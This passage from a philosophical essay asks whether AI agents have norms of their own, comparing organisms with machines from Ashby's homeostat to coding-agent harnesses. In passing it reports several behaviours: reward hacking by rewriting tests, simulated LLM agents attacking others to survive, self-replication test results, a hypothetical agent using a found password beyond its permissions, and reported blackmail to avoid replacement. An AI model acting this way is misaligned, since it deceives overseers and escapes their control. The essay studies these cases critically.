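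Artiga and Martínez argue in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function* that this solution turns the account into a version of its rival. The larger system produces a donkey's semen only because earlier semen produced the donkey. The semen therefore gets its function from something that earlier semen did, which is the kind of fact that historical theories of function cite. They also point out that no portion of semen helps to maintain itself. It helps to produce other semen a generation later, so it meets both of the first two conditions only if all the semen in the line counts as one scattered thing. They add that hearts have also kept the donkey line going, so there is no good reason to explain the functions of hearts and semen differently.

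Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that the larger system is not a line of ancestors and descendants. They compare it to the heart and lungs of one animal. The heart maintains the lungs, the lungs then maintain the heart, and the heart then maintains the lungs again. Events in time never return to their starting point, so this sequence is a circle only if the earlier and later heart count as the same one. All descriptions of closure leave time out in this way. In a description that covers parent and offspring, the semen of both has the same place in the pattern, and they accept that it counts as one functional trait. On this view, present and even future contributions can give a trait its function.

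The reply clarifies what closure means, but it treats two kinds of sameness alike. An animal's heart at two moments is one continuous object that the body keeps repairing, while a father's semen and his son's are connected only through reproduction. A defender of the organizational account could accept that reproductive traits get their functions from history and keep the account for hearts and pumps. This division would be reasonable, since a heart maintains the animal that has it and semen does not. Mossio and Saborido reject it because they want a single definition of function, but an account of an agent's own norms does not obviously need one.

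### Whether it gives functions to too many things

In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that leaks a gas. The gas knocks out every scientist who tries to seal the leak, so the leak persists because of what it does, but nobody would say that its function is to knock out scientists. Mossio and colleagues can deny that the leak has a function because the hose does not produce several parts that maintain it in different ways.

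In *Against Organizational Functions*, Garson (2017) argues that panic disorder passes this test. A woman feels light-headed during yoga, takes the feeling for a heart attack and panics. Afterwards she watches for odd sensations, and so notices more of them. She also avoids the posture that frightened her, so she never learns that it is harmless. Her watchfulness, her false belief and her panic attacks are distinct, and each helps keep the others going. On the organizational account, her watchfulness seems to have the function of bringing on more attacks, whereas a doctor would call it part of the disorder.

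The natural reply is that a part has a function only if it helps maintain the whole organism, which panic attacks rarely do. Garson answers that the account is supposed to apply to any system with the right organization, and that its defenders have applied it even to ecosystems. He also considers whether the parts of panic disorder might have functions for the disorder, much as parts of a tumour have functions for the tumour. He does not rule this out, but denies that helping something persist is enough to show that a part has a function for it.

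Another objection is that the disorder does not produce its own parts, because the woman's body grows and feeds the neurons involved. But this is equally true of nail-biting, and panic disorder closely resembles a self-sustaining habit. Excluding panic disorder for this reason, or by counting only what maintains the whole organism, would also mean denying that habits have their own norms, and so giving up the most promising route to an agent without a metabolism. If habits do have their own norms, panic disorder probably does too, and what is good for the disorder is bad for the woman. This position is consistent, but it makes a norm much weaker than what a doctor means by healthy functioning.

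Peter McLaughlin tries to exclude such cases by requiring that a function benefit a system that has a good of its own. A leaking hose has no good, so nothing can benefit it. Garson objects that McLaughlin does not explain what it is to have a good, and he suspects that any explanation would bring in values that a purely scientific theory of function is supposed to avoid.

### Four kinds of artificial norm

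A thermostat has one goal, but several standards can apply to an AI agent at once. Four kinds of artificial norm differ in who sets them, what failure does to the system and whether the system can change them:

| Norm | Who sets it | What happens to the system when it fails | Whether the system can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmed set point, such as 23 °C | the manufacturer or user | nothing | no, or only by a rule that people wrote |
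| A reward signal in training | the developers | the training program changes it | not usually |
| A trained disposition, such as running the tests after every change to a program | nobody directly, though developers choose the training that produces it | nothing at the time, though developers may retrain or replace it | it can depart from the disposition during a task, but lasting change usually takes more training |
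| An instruction in a prompt, the text that starts a task | the user, or another program | nothing, though the user may try again | it can interpret, question or decline the instruction |

A set point can change without becoming the system's own. Some thermostats learn to turn the heating down at night after the householder has done so repeatedly, but the householder still supplies the standard for the new target. The body also revises its target temperature, for example when an infection causes a fever. Because too high a fever can kill, the new target is still subject to the body's need to survive.

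Failure has more effect on a system that learns from a reward signal. After each attempt at a task, a training program gives the model a score and adjusts its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike a bacterium that lacks food, a model that gets a low score does not lose anything it needs to continue. In some common methods, the model does not change at all if its attempts all get the same score, however low.

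A model may also learn to get a high score without doing what its developers wanted. If the reward depends on whether a program passes its tests, the model might learn to rewrite the tests. The reward signal and the developers' intentions can therefore set different standards, but the developers supplied both, so this does not show that either standard belongs to the model. Whether learning from rewards is enough for agency is a separate dispute.

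A trained disposition is the closest of the four to a norm that a person has internalized. A child who is taught to tell the truth may grow into an adult who does so even when nobody would find out. She has adopted the norm, so by Barandiaran and colleagues' standard it is her own. Similarly, a trained model may run the tests without being prompted to, and correct itself if it skips them, with nobody enforcing the standard at the time. But the disposition does not depend on the model's acting on it. A person's habit of telling the truth may weaken if she starts to lie, whereas a model's parameters usually stay fixed in use and would be the same after a year in storage. The disposition therefore isn't self-sustaining even in the way that nail-biting is. It would come closer to sustaining itself if the model kept learning from its own behaviour.

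A model's trained dispositions are hard to classify under theories of function. *Artifacts and organisms* examines the widespread idea that the functions of organisms and artefacts can be explained by combining a theory based on selection with one based on people's intentions. But natural selection did not produce a model's dispositions, and developers may never have intended a particular one. According to a review of *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Garson's theory treats natural selection as only one kind of selection. If training is another kind, then a disposition that training strengthened because it led to working code has the function of producing working code, regardless of what anyone wants now. Training might not qualify, because it often adjusts a single model gradually instead of choosing among many. Even if it does, the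 disposition could malfunction without affecting whether the model continues to exist.

An instruction in a prompt usually lasts only as long as the task. An agent told to delete a database might ask for confirmation or refuse, but it would do so because of its trained dispositions, which came partly from rewards that developers chose. An AI agent can thus use some of its norms to revise others, but the explanation of where its norms came from eventually leads back to people.

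However, a norm can be intrinsic even if the agent cannot revise it. A bacterium cannot revise its need for energy, yet that need is the organizational account's clearest example of an intrinsic norm. Revision matters to a different kind of ownership, the kind a person has when she examines what her parents taught her and decides whether to keep it. The organizational account has to distinguish a bacterium's norms from an AI agent's by what happens when each fails to meet them.

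If an AI model often fails at its tasks, customers may stop paying for it and the company may withdraw it. The model's survival then depends on what it does. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, call this kind of dependence extrinsic purposiveness. An artefact exists because of its effects, but only because someone with their own goals makes it for those effects.

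A system can have intrinsic norms even when its survival depends on someone else's goals. A farmer feeds a dairy cow because she gives milk, but she maintains some of the conditions she needs herself, by digesting the feed, repairing her tissues and regulating her temperature. In the model's case, customers and engineers maintain the hardware and stored parameters, and nothing in the model does what digestion and repair do for the cow.

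### Whether evolution is also a designer

Organisms did not choose their norms either. The aspartate receptor in *E. coli* and the human appetite for sugar came from evolution. If a model's norms cannot be its own because they came from outside, it seems that an organism's evolved norms cannot be its own.

The fact that evolution has no goals doesn't show that an organism's norms are its own. It shows only that nobody else owns them, since no one stands to a bacterium looking for food as a developer who wants a bug fixed stands to a coding agent. If a freak accident produced a working thermostat, its target temperature would belong to nobody. A designer's goals also need not displace a system's own. If chemists built a living cell to make insulin, making it would use energy that the cell needed for its own upkeep, so what was best for the chemists could be bad for the cell.

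The origin of a norm matters less than what sustains it now. The organizational account supports this view, since it holds that a trait that helped an organism's ancestors has no function today unless it still helps maintain the organism. An appetite for sugar, for example, may have helped people when sweet food was scarce and may harm them when it is plentiful. Evolution explains why they have the appetite, but whether following it is a mistake depends on what their bodies need now.

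The honeybee makes this answer harder to accept. When she stings a mammal, she does what natural selection favoured and dies as a result. Her behaviour looks rather like a machine obeying an outside instruction. A defender of the organizational account could say that she follows the norms of the colony, but then the norm behind her sting is not her own. The defender could also say that an animal's own norms include more than survival, but this would require a source of norms other than her self-maintenance.

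Gambarotto and Mossio also argue that natural selection cannot explain away an organism's purposes, because selection acts on organisms that already have them. But selection may not always act on things that have purposes. Garson discusses an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau, in which clay crystals copy themselves and some kinds spread faster than others. The crystals could evolve by natural selection without trying to do anything. The example doesn't show that organisms lack norms of their own, however. Bedau uses it to argue that selection alone is not enough to give something a function.

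If what sustains a norm matters more than its origin, it is a mistake to dismiss an AI agent's goals just because developers supplied them. The insulin cell would also have designers, but it would still have norms of its own, and so could a controller that had to keep renewing its own material. The objection to present AI agents has to be that people, rather than the agents' own activity, sustain the organization on which the agents' goals depend.

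## Machines built to maintain themselves

Engineers could answer this objection by building a machine whose own activity sustained it. Moreno and Etxeberria divide the problem in two: whether people could build an organization similar to a living one, and whether agency could rest on different organizing principles. Most attempts so far belong to the second kind, and the same four questions apply to each of them:

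- What does the system maintain?
- What produces the thing that it maintains?
- Does failure destroy the mechanism that does the regulating?
- Does the system repair its own parts?

For a bacterium, the answers are its own organization, its metabolism, yes and yes.

### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby built the homeostat out of military surplus parts and, according to the University of Illinois Archives, tested it successfully in March 1948. The British Library (2016), which holds his notebooks, describes it as a machine whose single purpose was to regain stability after a disturbance.

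It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet swung from its central position, the more current its unit sent to the other three. That current moved their magnets, which changed the currents they sent back. Depending on the strength and direction of these connections, the magnets either settled at the centre or swung further and further away from it. In the second case, the machine changed its own connections:

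1. When a magnet swung about 45° from the centre, a relay closed.
2. The relay started a switch, which moved the unit's connections to the next of 25 settings. Ashby had taken the values from a table of random numbers.
3. If the magnet stayed far from the centre, the switch moved on again.
4. Once a setting brought the magnet back, the relay opened and the switch stayed where it was.

With four such switches, the machine had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations to try. In one test of a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection, which made the magnet unstable, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth succeeded. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The machine found settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable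 when he removed it.

Ashby called this property ultrastability. An autopilot with its controls connected in reverse would make an aeroplane roll further and further until it crashed. An ultrastable autopilot would do the same only until the roll was large enough to trigger new connections, and it would keep the first connections that levelled the plane.

The homeostat kept the positions of its magnets stable. Ashby meant a magnet's swing to stand for an essential variable, but nothing in the machine broke down when the swing reached 45°. That angle mattered because the relay closed there, and a relay that closed at different positions would have given the machine a different goal. In another experiment, Ashby trained the machine to move its second magnet in the opposite direction to its first. Whenever the two moved the same way, he punished the machine by pushing the third magnet to an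 extreme position. After two punishments, the second magnet moved opposite to the first.

An animal could not search as freely as the homeostat, because a bad setting might kill it before it found one that worked. Ashby allowed for this by requiring that an organism's settings start to change before its essential variables reach their lethal limits. The homeostat shows how random changes can produce suitable behaviour once there is a standard for what counts as suitable, which Ashby had to supply himself.

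### Robots that saw left as right

People who wear goggles that invert what they see can slowly learn to move about normally. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with* (2010) recounts how Di Paolo modelled a 1962 experiment of this kind. His *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) describes the model, in which neural networks controlled simulated robots as they approached a series of lights. Each neuron had a range of normal activity, and its connections changed only when its activity left that range. Artificial evolution selected robots that reached the lights while keeping their neurons in range.

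Di Paolo then swapped left and right in the robots' vision, and they could no longer approach the lights. In most cases the swap also pushed neurons out of range, so the neurons' connections changed. After long periods of failure, the robots approached the lights again. They also recovered from large changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

The network kept the activity of its neurons stable, which was separate from reaching the lights. The two went together because Di Paolo had selected for both. In principle, a robot could bring its neurons back into range through some other behaviour, such as driving in circles in the dark. The robots also had no body to maintain, and one that never recovered would have kept failing until the simulation ended.

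Di Paolo described the results as preliminary. He returned to these models in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010) and asked whether habits might be autonomous identities beyond the organism itself. If so, a robot of this kind could have something of its own to lose, because inverting its vision would threaten a self-sustaining way of behaving as well as the activity of its neurons.

### Rewards from the state of a body

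In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a programmer usually decides what earns them. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the state of a body instead. Each bodily variable *i* has a present value *h* and a set point *h*\*. The drive, D, is the distance between the body's state and its set points, and the reward, r, for an action is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

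D = √( Σᵢ (hᵢ\* − hᵢ)² )

r = D(before) − D(after)

Their general formula has adjustable exponents, and this is its simplest version, in which D is an ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose an animal is 6 units short of energy and 8 units short of water. Its drive, D, is √(36 + 64) = 10. If it eats 6 units of food, only the water shortage remains, so D falls to 8 and the reward is 2. If it drinks 6 units of water instead, it is still 6 units short of energy and 2 short of water, so D falls to about 6.3 and the reward is about 3.7. If its energy were already at the set point, eating another 6 units would raise D from 8 to 10, giving a reward of −2. The value of food therefore depends on the animal's condition, whereas the classic pathway in *E. coli* operates regardless of the cell's condition.

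Adding up these rewards does not by itself favour a safe route. An animal whose drive falls straight from 10 to 2 collects 8, and so does one whose drive first rises to 15, because it collects −5 and then 13. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make later rewards count for less. If each step's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the direct route is still worth 8 but the detour only 6.7. They prove that, with such discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps deviations from the set points smallest over time, with later deviations counting for less.

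The formula has set points but no viability boundary. A drive of 15 counts only as worse than a drive of 10, even if 15 would be fatal, so a programmer who wants the agent to die there has to add a rule that ends the run. In a robot, *h* would also be a sensor reading, so a robot that could make its fuel gauge read full would earn the reward with an empty tank. An animal that lived on saccharin would make a similar mistake, but it would starve, and the brain that learned the preference would die too. When the robot runs out of fuel, what it has learned can stay in memory until somebody refills the tank.

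### Bodies that can come to harm

Engineers usually protect robots from damage. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose making robots vulnerable, so that failure has more serious consequences. Their bodies would be made of soft material with sensors throughout. Pressure, heat or a tear would register as a change in the robot's own condition, which it would have to regulate to keep working. Man and Damasio expect this to give meaning to the robot's perceptions and decisions, and think such machines might come to have an equivalent of feelings. The paper does not report a working robot of this kind.

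Damage to a soft robot could reach the sensors and circuits that do the regulating, which is an important difference from the homeostat. But a system can be easy to damage without depending on its own activity to keep existing. A rubber glove, for example, tears easily but will last for years in a drawer.

Self-healing materials might narrow this gap. The cut surfaces of some soft polymers rejoin when someone presses them together and warms them. A robot that detected a cut in its skin and warmed it would be repairing one of its own parts. If the skin also wore out steadily, the robot's body would last only as long as it kept making these repairs. The robot would still need people to make the heater and the polymer.

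### Language models that gather energy

Recent simulations use controllers that have already learned a great deal about survival from human writing. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a simulated 30-by-30 grid scattered with food. At every step, the simulation described the agent's surroundings and energy to the model and prompted it for its thoughts and next action. Staying still used 1 unit of energy, moving used 2 and reproducing used 150, while food provided 50. The simulation removed any agent that ran out of energy.

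The prompt did not tell the models to survive. It did tell them that an agent without energy would "die", and that they could "attack and kill" others to take their energy. When food was plentiful, the agents gathered it and reproduced without any instruction to do so. Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Five of the eight models never attacked. The other three did, but one added sentence, which described the agent as a player in a simulation game, changed the results for two of them:

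| Model | Trials with an attack, original prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku did nearly the reverse of GPT-4o and gave energy away in 83.3 per cent of trials with the original prompt.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since the attacks mostly stopped when the prompt described a game. A simpler explanation fits the result at least as well. A prompt about dying and killing resembles the start of a survival story, and a language model tends to continue a text in the way it began. Their own account is similar, since they trace the behaviour to the reasoning about survival that fills human writing, and they leave open whether the models form goals or match patterns. The sample also appears small. They do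 not state how many trials they ran, but the percentages and the spread of the results fit six per condition, in which case GPT-4o's attacks fell from five trials to one.

In another test, Masumori and Ikegami instructed an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When poison lay on the path, compliance fell from 100 to 33.3 per cent for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while three other models still always complied. They conclude that some models put self-preservation before the task. But the prompt warned that an agent that stepped on the poison would soon die, and a dead agent cannot fetch treasure. The models that always complied despite the poison advanced only about half as far as they did on the safe path, presumably because the poison killed their agents. A model could therefore reasonably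 turn back even if it did not value survival, because going on might kill the agent before it reached the treasure. A clearer test would let the agent deliver the treasure before it died.

None of this put a language model at risk. An agent's energy was a number in the simulation, and when it ran out, the simulation stopped calling the model for that agent's moves. The model stayed on its vendor's servers and could still be controlling other agents in the same world. In *From Text to Life*, Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) point out that language models are dormant until something calls them, and that researchers often consider self-sustainability out of reach for digital agents.

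The agents did depend on one real resource, money. Masumori and Ikegami ran the reproduction experiment with GPT-4o-mini alone because the population grew so fast that the fees for calling the models became prohibitive. Gathering simulated food did not pay those fees, and every new agent increased them.

### Tests of self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself to other computers and pay for them would depend more literally on its own behaviour. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the skills this would require. The tests cover obtaining resources and a model's parameters, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running for a long time. The five models tested succeeded at many of the separate tasks, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute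 concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the end of the same year, describes a steep rise in success since 2023, but cautions that success in controlled settings does not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world.

Completing the whole sequence is harder than succeeding at separate tasks. A system with an independent 70 per cent chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four about 24 per cent of the time, unless it could retry the stages it failed. The tests also measure what models can do when instructed, not whether they would do it unprompted. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

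A system that copies itself to a second computer is not yet maintaining itself, because the new copy does nothing to repair the first. But the system might also replace lost copies. If a model's parameters and the program that restores them could each restore the other, they would come fairly close to a closure of constraints. The computers would be outside the system, as sunlight is outside a plant. Deleting every copy would also destroy the means of replacing them.

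The main difference from a cell would be that a cell's parts wear out continually, whereas the system would have to restore a stored copy only after a disk failed or somebody deleted the copy. It is harder to decide whether this is a difference in kind or only in speed, since disks do fail eventually. Slow decay still counts as decay under the definition of closure, but someone who requires a far-from-equilibrium system would object that the copies, like rocks, can persist for long periods without upkeep.

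### Survival behaviour and what depends on it

| System | What it maintains | What produces that | Does failure destroy the regulator? | Does it repair its parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | the positions of four magnets | currents between units that Ashby built | no | no |
| Di Paolo's robots | the activity of simulated neurons | a network that artificial evolution selected | no | no, though its connections change |
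| Homeostatic reinforcement learner | closeness to its set points | its own actions, with set points from a programmer | no, unless a programmer adds a rule | no |
| Soft robot (proposed) | the condition of its body | manufacturers | possibly | possibly, with self-healing material |
| Language-model agents in the simulation | a number that stands for energy | foraging, under the simulation's rules | no | no |
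| Self-replicating AI system (hypothetical) | running copies of itself | its own copying, on computers that people make | yes, if every copy is lost | it replaces copies but not computers |

One way to test whether a system's organization depends on behaviour that looks like survival is to stop the behaviour, change nothing else and observe what breaks down. If GPT-4o's agents had all stood still, their energy would have reached zero and the simulation would have removed them, but GPT-4o would have been unaffected. A bacterium that stops taking in food, however, loses the ability to do so again.

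*Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside insects, has constitutive autonomy because its own metabolism builds and maintains it, yet it does almost nothing that an observer would recognize as trying to survive. By contrast, GPT-4o's agents attacked their neighbours and apologized for it, though no part of GPT-4o depended on the outcome. How hard a system appears to fight for its existence is therefore poor evidence of whether it has constitutive autonomy.

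Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, make a similar point about robots and software agents, whose existence does not directly depend on what they do. They wrote that designing a group of programs that together meet the 2009 definition of agency was not impossible in principle, but that nobody had yet done it. Designers would have to set up conditions in which the parts' interactions produce a further system with needs of its own, whereas Ashby could install the norms in his relay himself. Chemists who try to make protocells face the same task with molecules. If they succeed, the answers to all four questions will be the same for a protocell as for a bacterium, though few people would call it a machine.

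## Whether the action loops of AI agents count as interactive autonomy

Companies design AI agents to work through long tasks by acting on their surroundings and adjusting to the results, which looks a lot like interactive autonomy. They do not design the agents to maintain themselves, which constitutive autonomy requires. AI agents are therefore a good test of whether interactive autonomy can exist without constitutive autonomy.

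### How the loop works

A language model on its own only turns one text into another. To make an agent, engineers put a program around the model, which they call a harness. It calls the model repeatedly and carries out what the model requests. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) gives the complete loop of a research prototype in 18 lines of code. In outline, such a loop has six steps:

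1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. This includes standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the task and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model responds with a request, such as to open a file or run a command.
3. The harness checks whether it may carry out the request, and does so if it may.
4. The harness adds the result to the record.
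5. The harness assembles a new context and calls the model again.
6. The loop stops when the model requests an action called "finish", or when it reaches a maximum number of passes.

The model's parameters stay the same throughout, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything that will matter later has to be in the text. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

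The context has a maximum length, measured in tokens, or short pieces of text. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Code with room for 200,000 tokens and a version of OpenAI's Codex with room for 272,000. When the context was about 80 per cent full in Claude Code, or 90 per cent full in Codex, the harness replaced most of the record with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Most of what compaction shortens comes from the agent's exchanges with its environment. *CliffCompaction* (2026) found that when one agent worked on a set of command-line tasks, the results of tool calls made up 56 per cent of the tokens and the calls themselves another 28 per cent.

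A summary can leave out something important. In an example from *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex is fixing a bug and may be unable to finish the repair if compaction discards the details of a failed test.

### A repair that takes all night

Suppose a company's billing program charges some customers twice on the night the clocks go back. An engineer gives the bug report to a coding agent and goes home. The agent searches the code and finds that the program identifies payments by local time, and half past one happens twice that night. It writes a test that reproduces the double charge, then changes the program to use universal time. The new test passes, but eleven older tests now fail because they were written for local times.

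The agent works through them one by one. If the instructions and the task take up 20,000 tokens and each pass adds 4,000, the context reaches 160,000 tokens after 35 passes, and the harness compacts it into a summary. The summary omits why two of the older tests still fail, so the agent runs them again, finds the reason and saves it in a notes file. At three in the morning, every test passes, the model requests "finish" and the run ends.

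To apply Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of individuality, one first has to decide which part of all this is the agent. Barandiaran and Almendros had the same difficulty with chat systems, where the candidates include the text, the network that transforms it and the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it processes. The coding agent has at least three candidates:

| Candidate | What the repair changes in it | What keeps it in existence |
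|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | nothing | the company that stores them |
| The run, meaning the active loop with its record and notes | the record and notes grow, and compaction shortens the record | the harness and the computer, until the task ends |
| The harness, with its tools and permissions | usually nothing | its developers |

The parameters are a poor candidate because nothing that happens during the repair changes them, and the same model may be working on thousands of other tasks at that moment. The harness is more like the place where the work is done than the thing doing it. The run is the best candidate because its earlier actions affect its later ones. Its processes also depend on each other, since the model's requests produce results that shape its next requests. This may satisfy the wording of the 2009 definition, which requires a network of processes that enable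 one another, but the water cycle satisfies that clause too. The run does nothing to maintain the model, harness or computer that make this loop possible.

The coding agent does better on interactional asymmetry. Opening a file is an ordinary exchange with the environment, whereas modulation changes the conditions under which later exchanges happen. Adding the new test was modulation, because a later double charge would produce a failure that the agent could detect. Loading a new tool is also modulation. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, Claude Code has 43 tools but initially loads only some of them, and the model can search for others as it needs them. The file of notes also counts, because the conditions in the definition include constraints inside the agent, and the saved explanation changes how the run responds to those two tests.

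Compaction is a harder case. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the code of coding agents and found only one, Cline, that lets the model decide when to compact its context. In the others that compact it, a rule in the harness triggers compaction. If the agent is the model, something else rewrites its memory, as the mother cat moves the kitten, but if the agent is the run, which includes the active harness, it rewrites its own memory. The case for asymmetry therefore depends on whether the run can be treated as an individual.

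Compaction is also the part of the loop that most resembles adaptivity. The space left in the context is like an essential variable: it shrinks as the run continues, and if it reached zero the run could not go on as before. The harness compacts the context before the space runs out. But it does so to let the agent finish the repair, and the run then ends, however much space remains.

This makes it hard to find a norm that belongs to the run itself. If the tests had still failed in the morning, the run would have violated the standards of the engineer and her company. The agent wrote one of the tests, but only to reproduce a fault that somebody else wanted fixed. Success ends the run, whereas a bacterium that finds food can go on looking for more. If the run had a norm of continuing, it would do best never to request "finish". Salmon also die after succeeding at spawning, but by then they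 have spent years keeping themselves alive, while the run has kept itself going only as far as the repair required.

### Three verdicts and their premises

Barandiaran and Almendros applied the same three conditions to language models, mainly ChatGPT. They concluded that such models lack individuality and norms of their own, and partly lack interactional asymmetry. They compare a chat model given a prompt to something rolling downhill, and say that adding memory, planning and tools lets it reshape the slope as it rolls. They hold that even with these additions the model has no purposes. Its text is structured like purposeful writing because it learned from people who had purposes, and further training keeps that text within bounds people find acceptable. They call such a system an interlocutor automaton, or a "library-that-talks".

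They also describe how these systems change human agency. A model can assist someone by carrying out a command, or extend her abilities as a notebook extends her memory. They call a third form midtended agency, which arises when a model that has adapted to a writer's style keeps completing her sentences. She may accept as her own a phrase she did not write, so her intention forms partly through her interaction with the model. Programmers who use automatic completion can experience something similar. The overnight repair is closer to assistance, because the engineer takes no part between giving the task and seeing the result.

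Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can be an agent. In their view, an organism lives in a "large world" of ill-defined problems and has to work out what is relevant before reasoning about it, whereas an algorithm exists in a "small world" and can solve only problems that its rules already contain, explicitly or implicitly. They add that because nothing is at stake for an algorithm, it pursues nothing by itself and something outside it has to start it.

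Soto and Sonnenschein stress that an organism's functions cannot be separated from the molecules that carry them out, whereas software can move from one computer to another. An AI agent could not produce its own hardware, and it would be unclear whether the agent or its creator should judge the success of its actions.

Some of these premises fit a chat system better than an agent that works all night:

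| Premise | Who relies on it | Does it hold for long-running agents? |
|---|---|---|
| The system only reacts to prompts | Barandiaran and Almendros | only partly, since its own earlier actions prompt most of its steps |
| It does not recognize its mistakes unless prompted | Barandiaran and Almendros | only partly, since a failed test can prompt a correction with nobody present |
| Something outside it has to start it | Jaeger and colleagues | yes, at least the first time |
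| It can solve only problems that its rules already contain | Jaeger and colleagues | hard to test |
| It does not make or repair its hardware | Soto and Sonnenschein | yes |
| Its norms come from outside | all three | yes for the coding agent |

Barandiaran and Almendros also expected errors to accumulate when no human was there to catch them. An agent that got each step right 98 per cent of the time would complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. An agent that runs tests can correct some of its mistakes, so this calculation alone doesn't determine its reliability. They treated reliability as an open empirical question, separate from the three conditions, and even a perfectly reliable coding agent would still be working to somebody else's standard.

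The small-world premise is hard to assess because of the word "implicitly". A coding agent may have to find the one relevant line in thousands of files that its developers never saw. Jaeger and colleagues could say that the solution was implicit in the model's rules, but they could say the same of anything an agent did. Their premise may be true as a claim about computation, but it does not identify any repair that a coding agent will be unable to make.

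An algorithm does need something to start it, but this does not distinguish it from an organism. As Jaeger and colleagues point out, a cell cannot start its own processes from nothing, and every known cell inherits them already running from a parent. It matters more whether a system keeps itself going once something has started it.

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) concluded that language models were not yet agents, but their argument does not depend on self-maintenance. They require that what a system does depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, and they suggested that adding stored memories and tools might make language models agents. A coding agent that keeps its notes from one task to the next has some of these additions. A bacterium would probably fail their test, since they think single-celled organisms respond in the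 way typical of their kind rather than according to individual experience.

### Agents that wake themselves

Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, still judge language models non-autonomous and discuss recent tools that carry out whole tasks for people. They observe that conversations with these systems happen only when a human user prompts them. This is true of conversations, but some agents now act without waiting for a message.

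In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six such agents for about twelve weeks, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A timer woke each agent at intervals. The agent then received files describing who it was and how it should act, and it could rewrite them for its next waking. At first, one agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it.

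Every call to a model cost money, and an agent that ran out of money would stop. The agents began with $600 and had to earn more, but none earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In the twelfth or thirteenth week, one agent sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5.

The agents did become more active on their own. The share of spontaneous messages, defined as those sent when nobody had sent a message in the previous 15 minutes, rose from very little to a majority. But this rise followed a change to the standing instructions, which had described the agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and told it not to pursue self-preservation. Masumori and colleagues replaced this with a description of the agent as artificial life living in the real world, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new description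 from anything that emerged by itself.

They also report that a model that is good at solving assigned problems is much worse at finding and solving problems that would help it persist. A bacterium is nearly the opposite, since it can do very little except persist. They classify coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex as sophisticated automation, and do not claim that their own agents are fully autonomous.

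Agents also sometimes go beyond what people have asked of them. This is good evidence that they are hard to control, but weak evidence that they have norms of their own. Suppose the billing agent has no permission to read the payment records, but finds a password in an old file and uses it. The engineer did not want this, so her instructions do not fully explain it. But the agent needs the records only for the repair, not for itself, and it may have used the password because its training rewarded finished repairs. Masumori and colleagues mention Anthropic's report of models that resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. This looks more like self-maintenance, but that resemblance can be misleading, as it was with the simulated agents that fought over food.

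### The case for "no"

The simplest argument against interactive autonomy in AI agents is that Moreno and Mossio define it as part of self-maintenance, and the coding agent does not maintain itself. Jaeger and colleagues also put constitutive autonomy first, describing the interactive dimension as what an organism can do once it has achieved basic self-manufacture.

The conclusion follows immediately from this definition, and that is the argument's weakness. If interactive autonomy only means regulation by a system's own norms, the argument needs the further premise that self-maintenance is the only source of such norms. The overnight repair gives that premise some support, because every standard in it can be traced to the engineer, her company or the model's developers. Learning from rewards did not give the agent norms of its own either. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026)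 says that reinforcement learning captures an important aspect of normativity, because evaluation is part of the agent's continuing interaction and learning. But the billing agent's parameters did not change that night, and the rewards that had shaped them came from developers.

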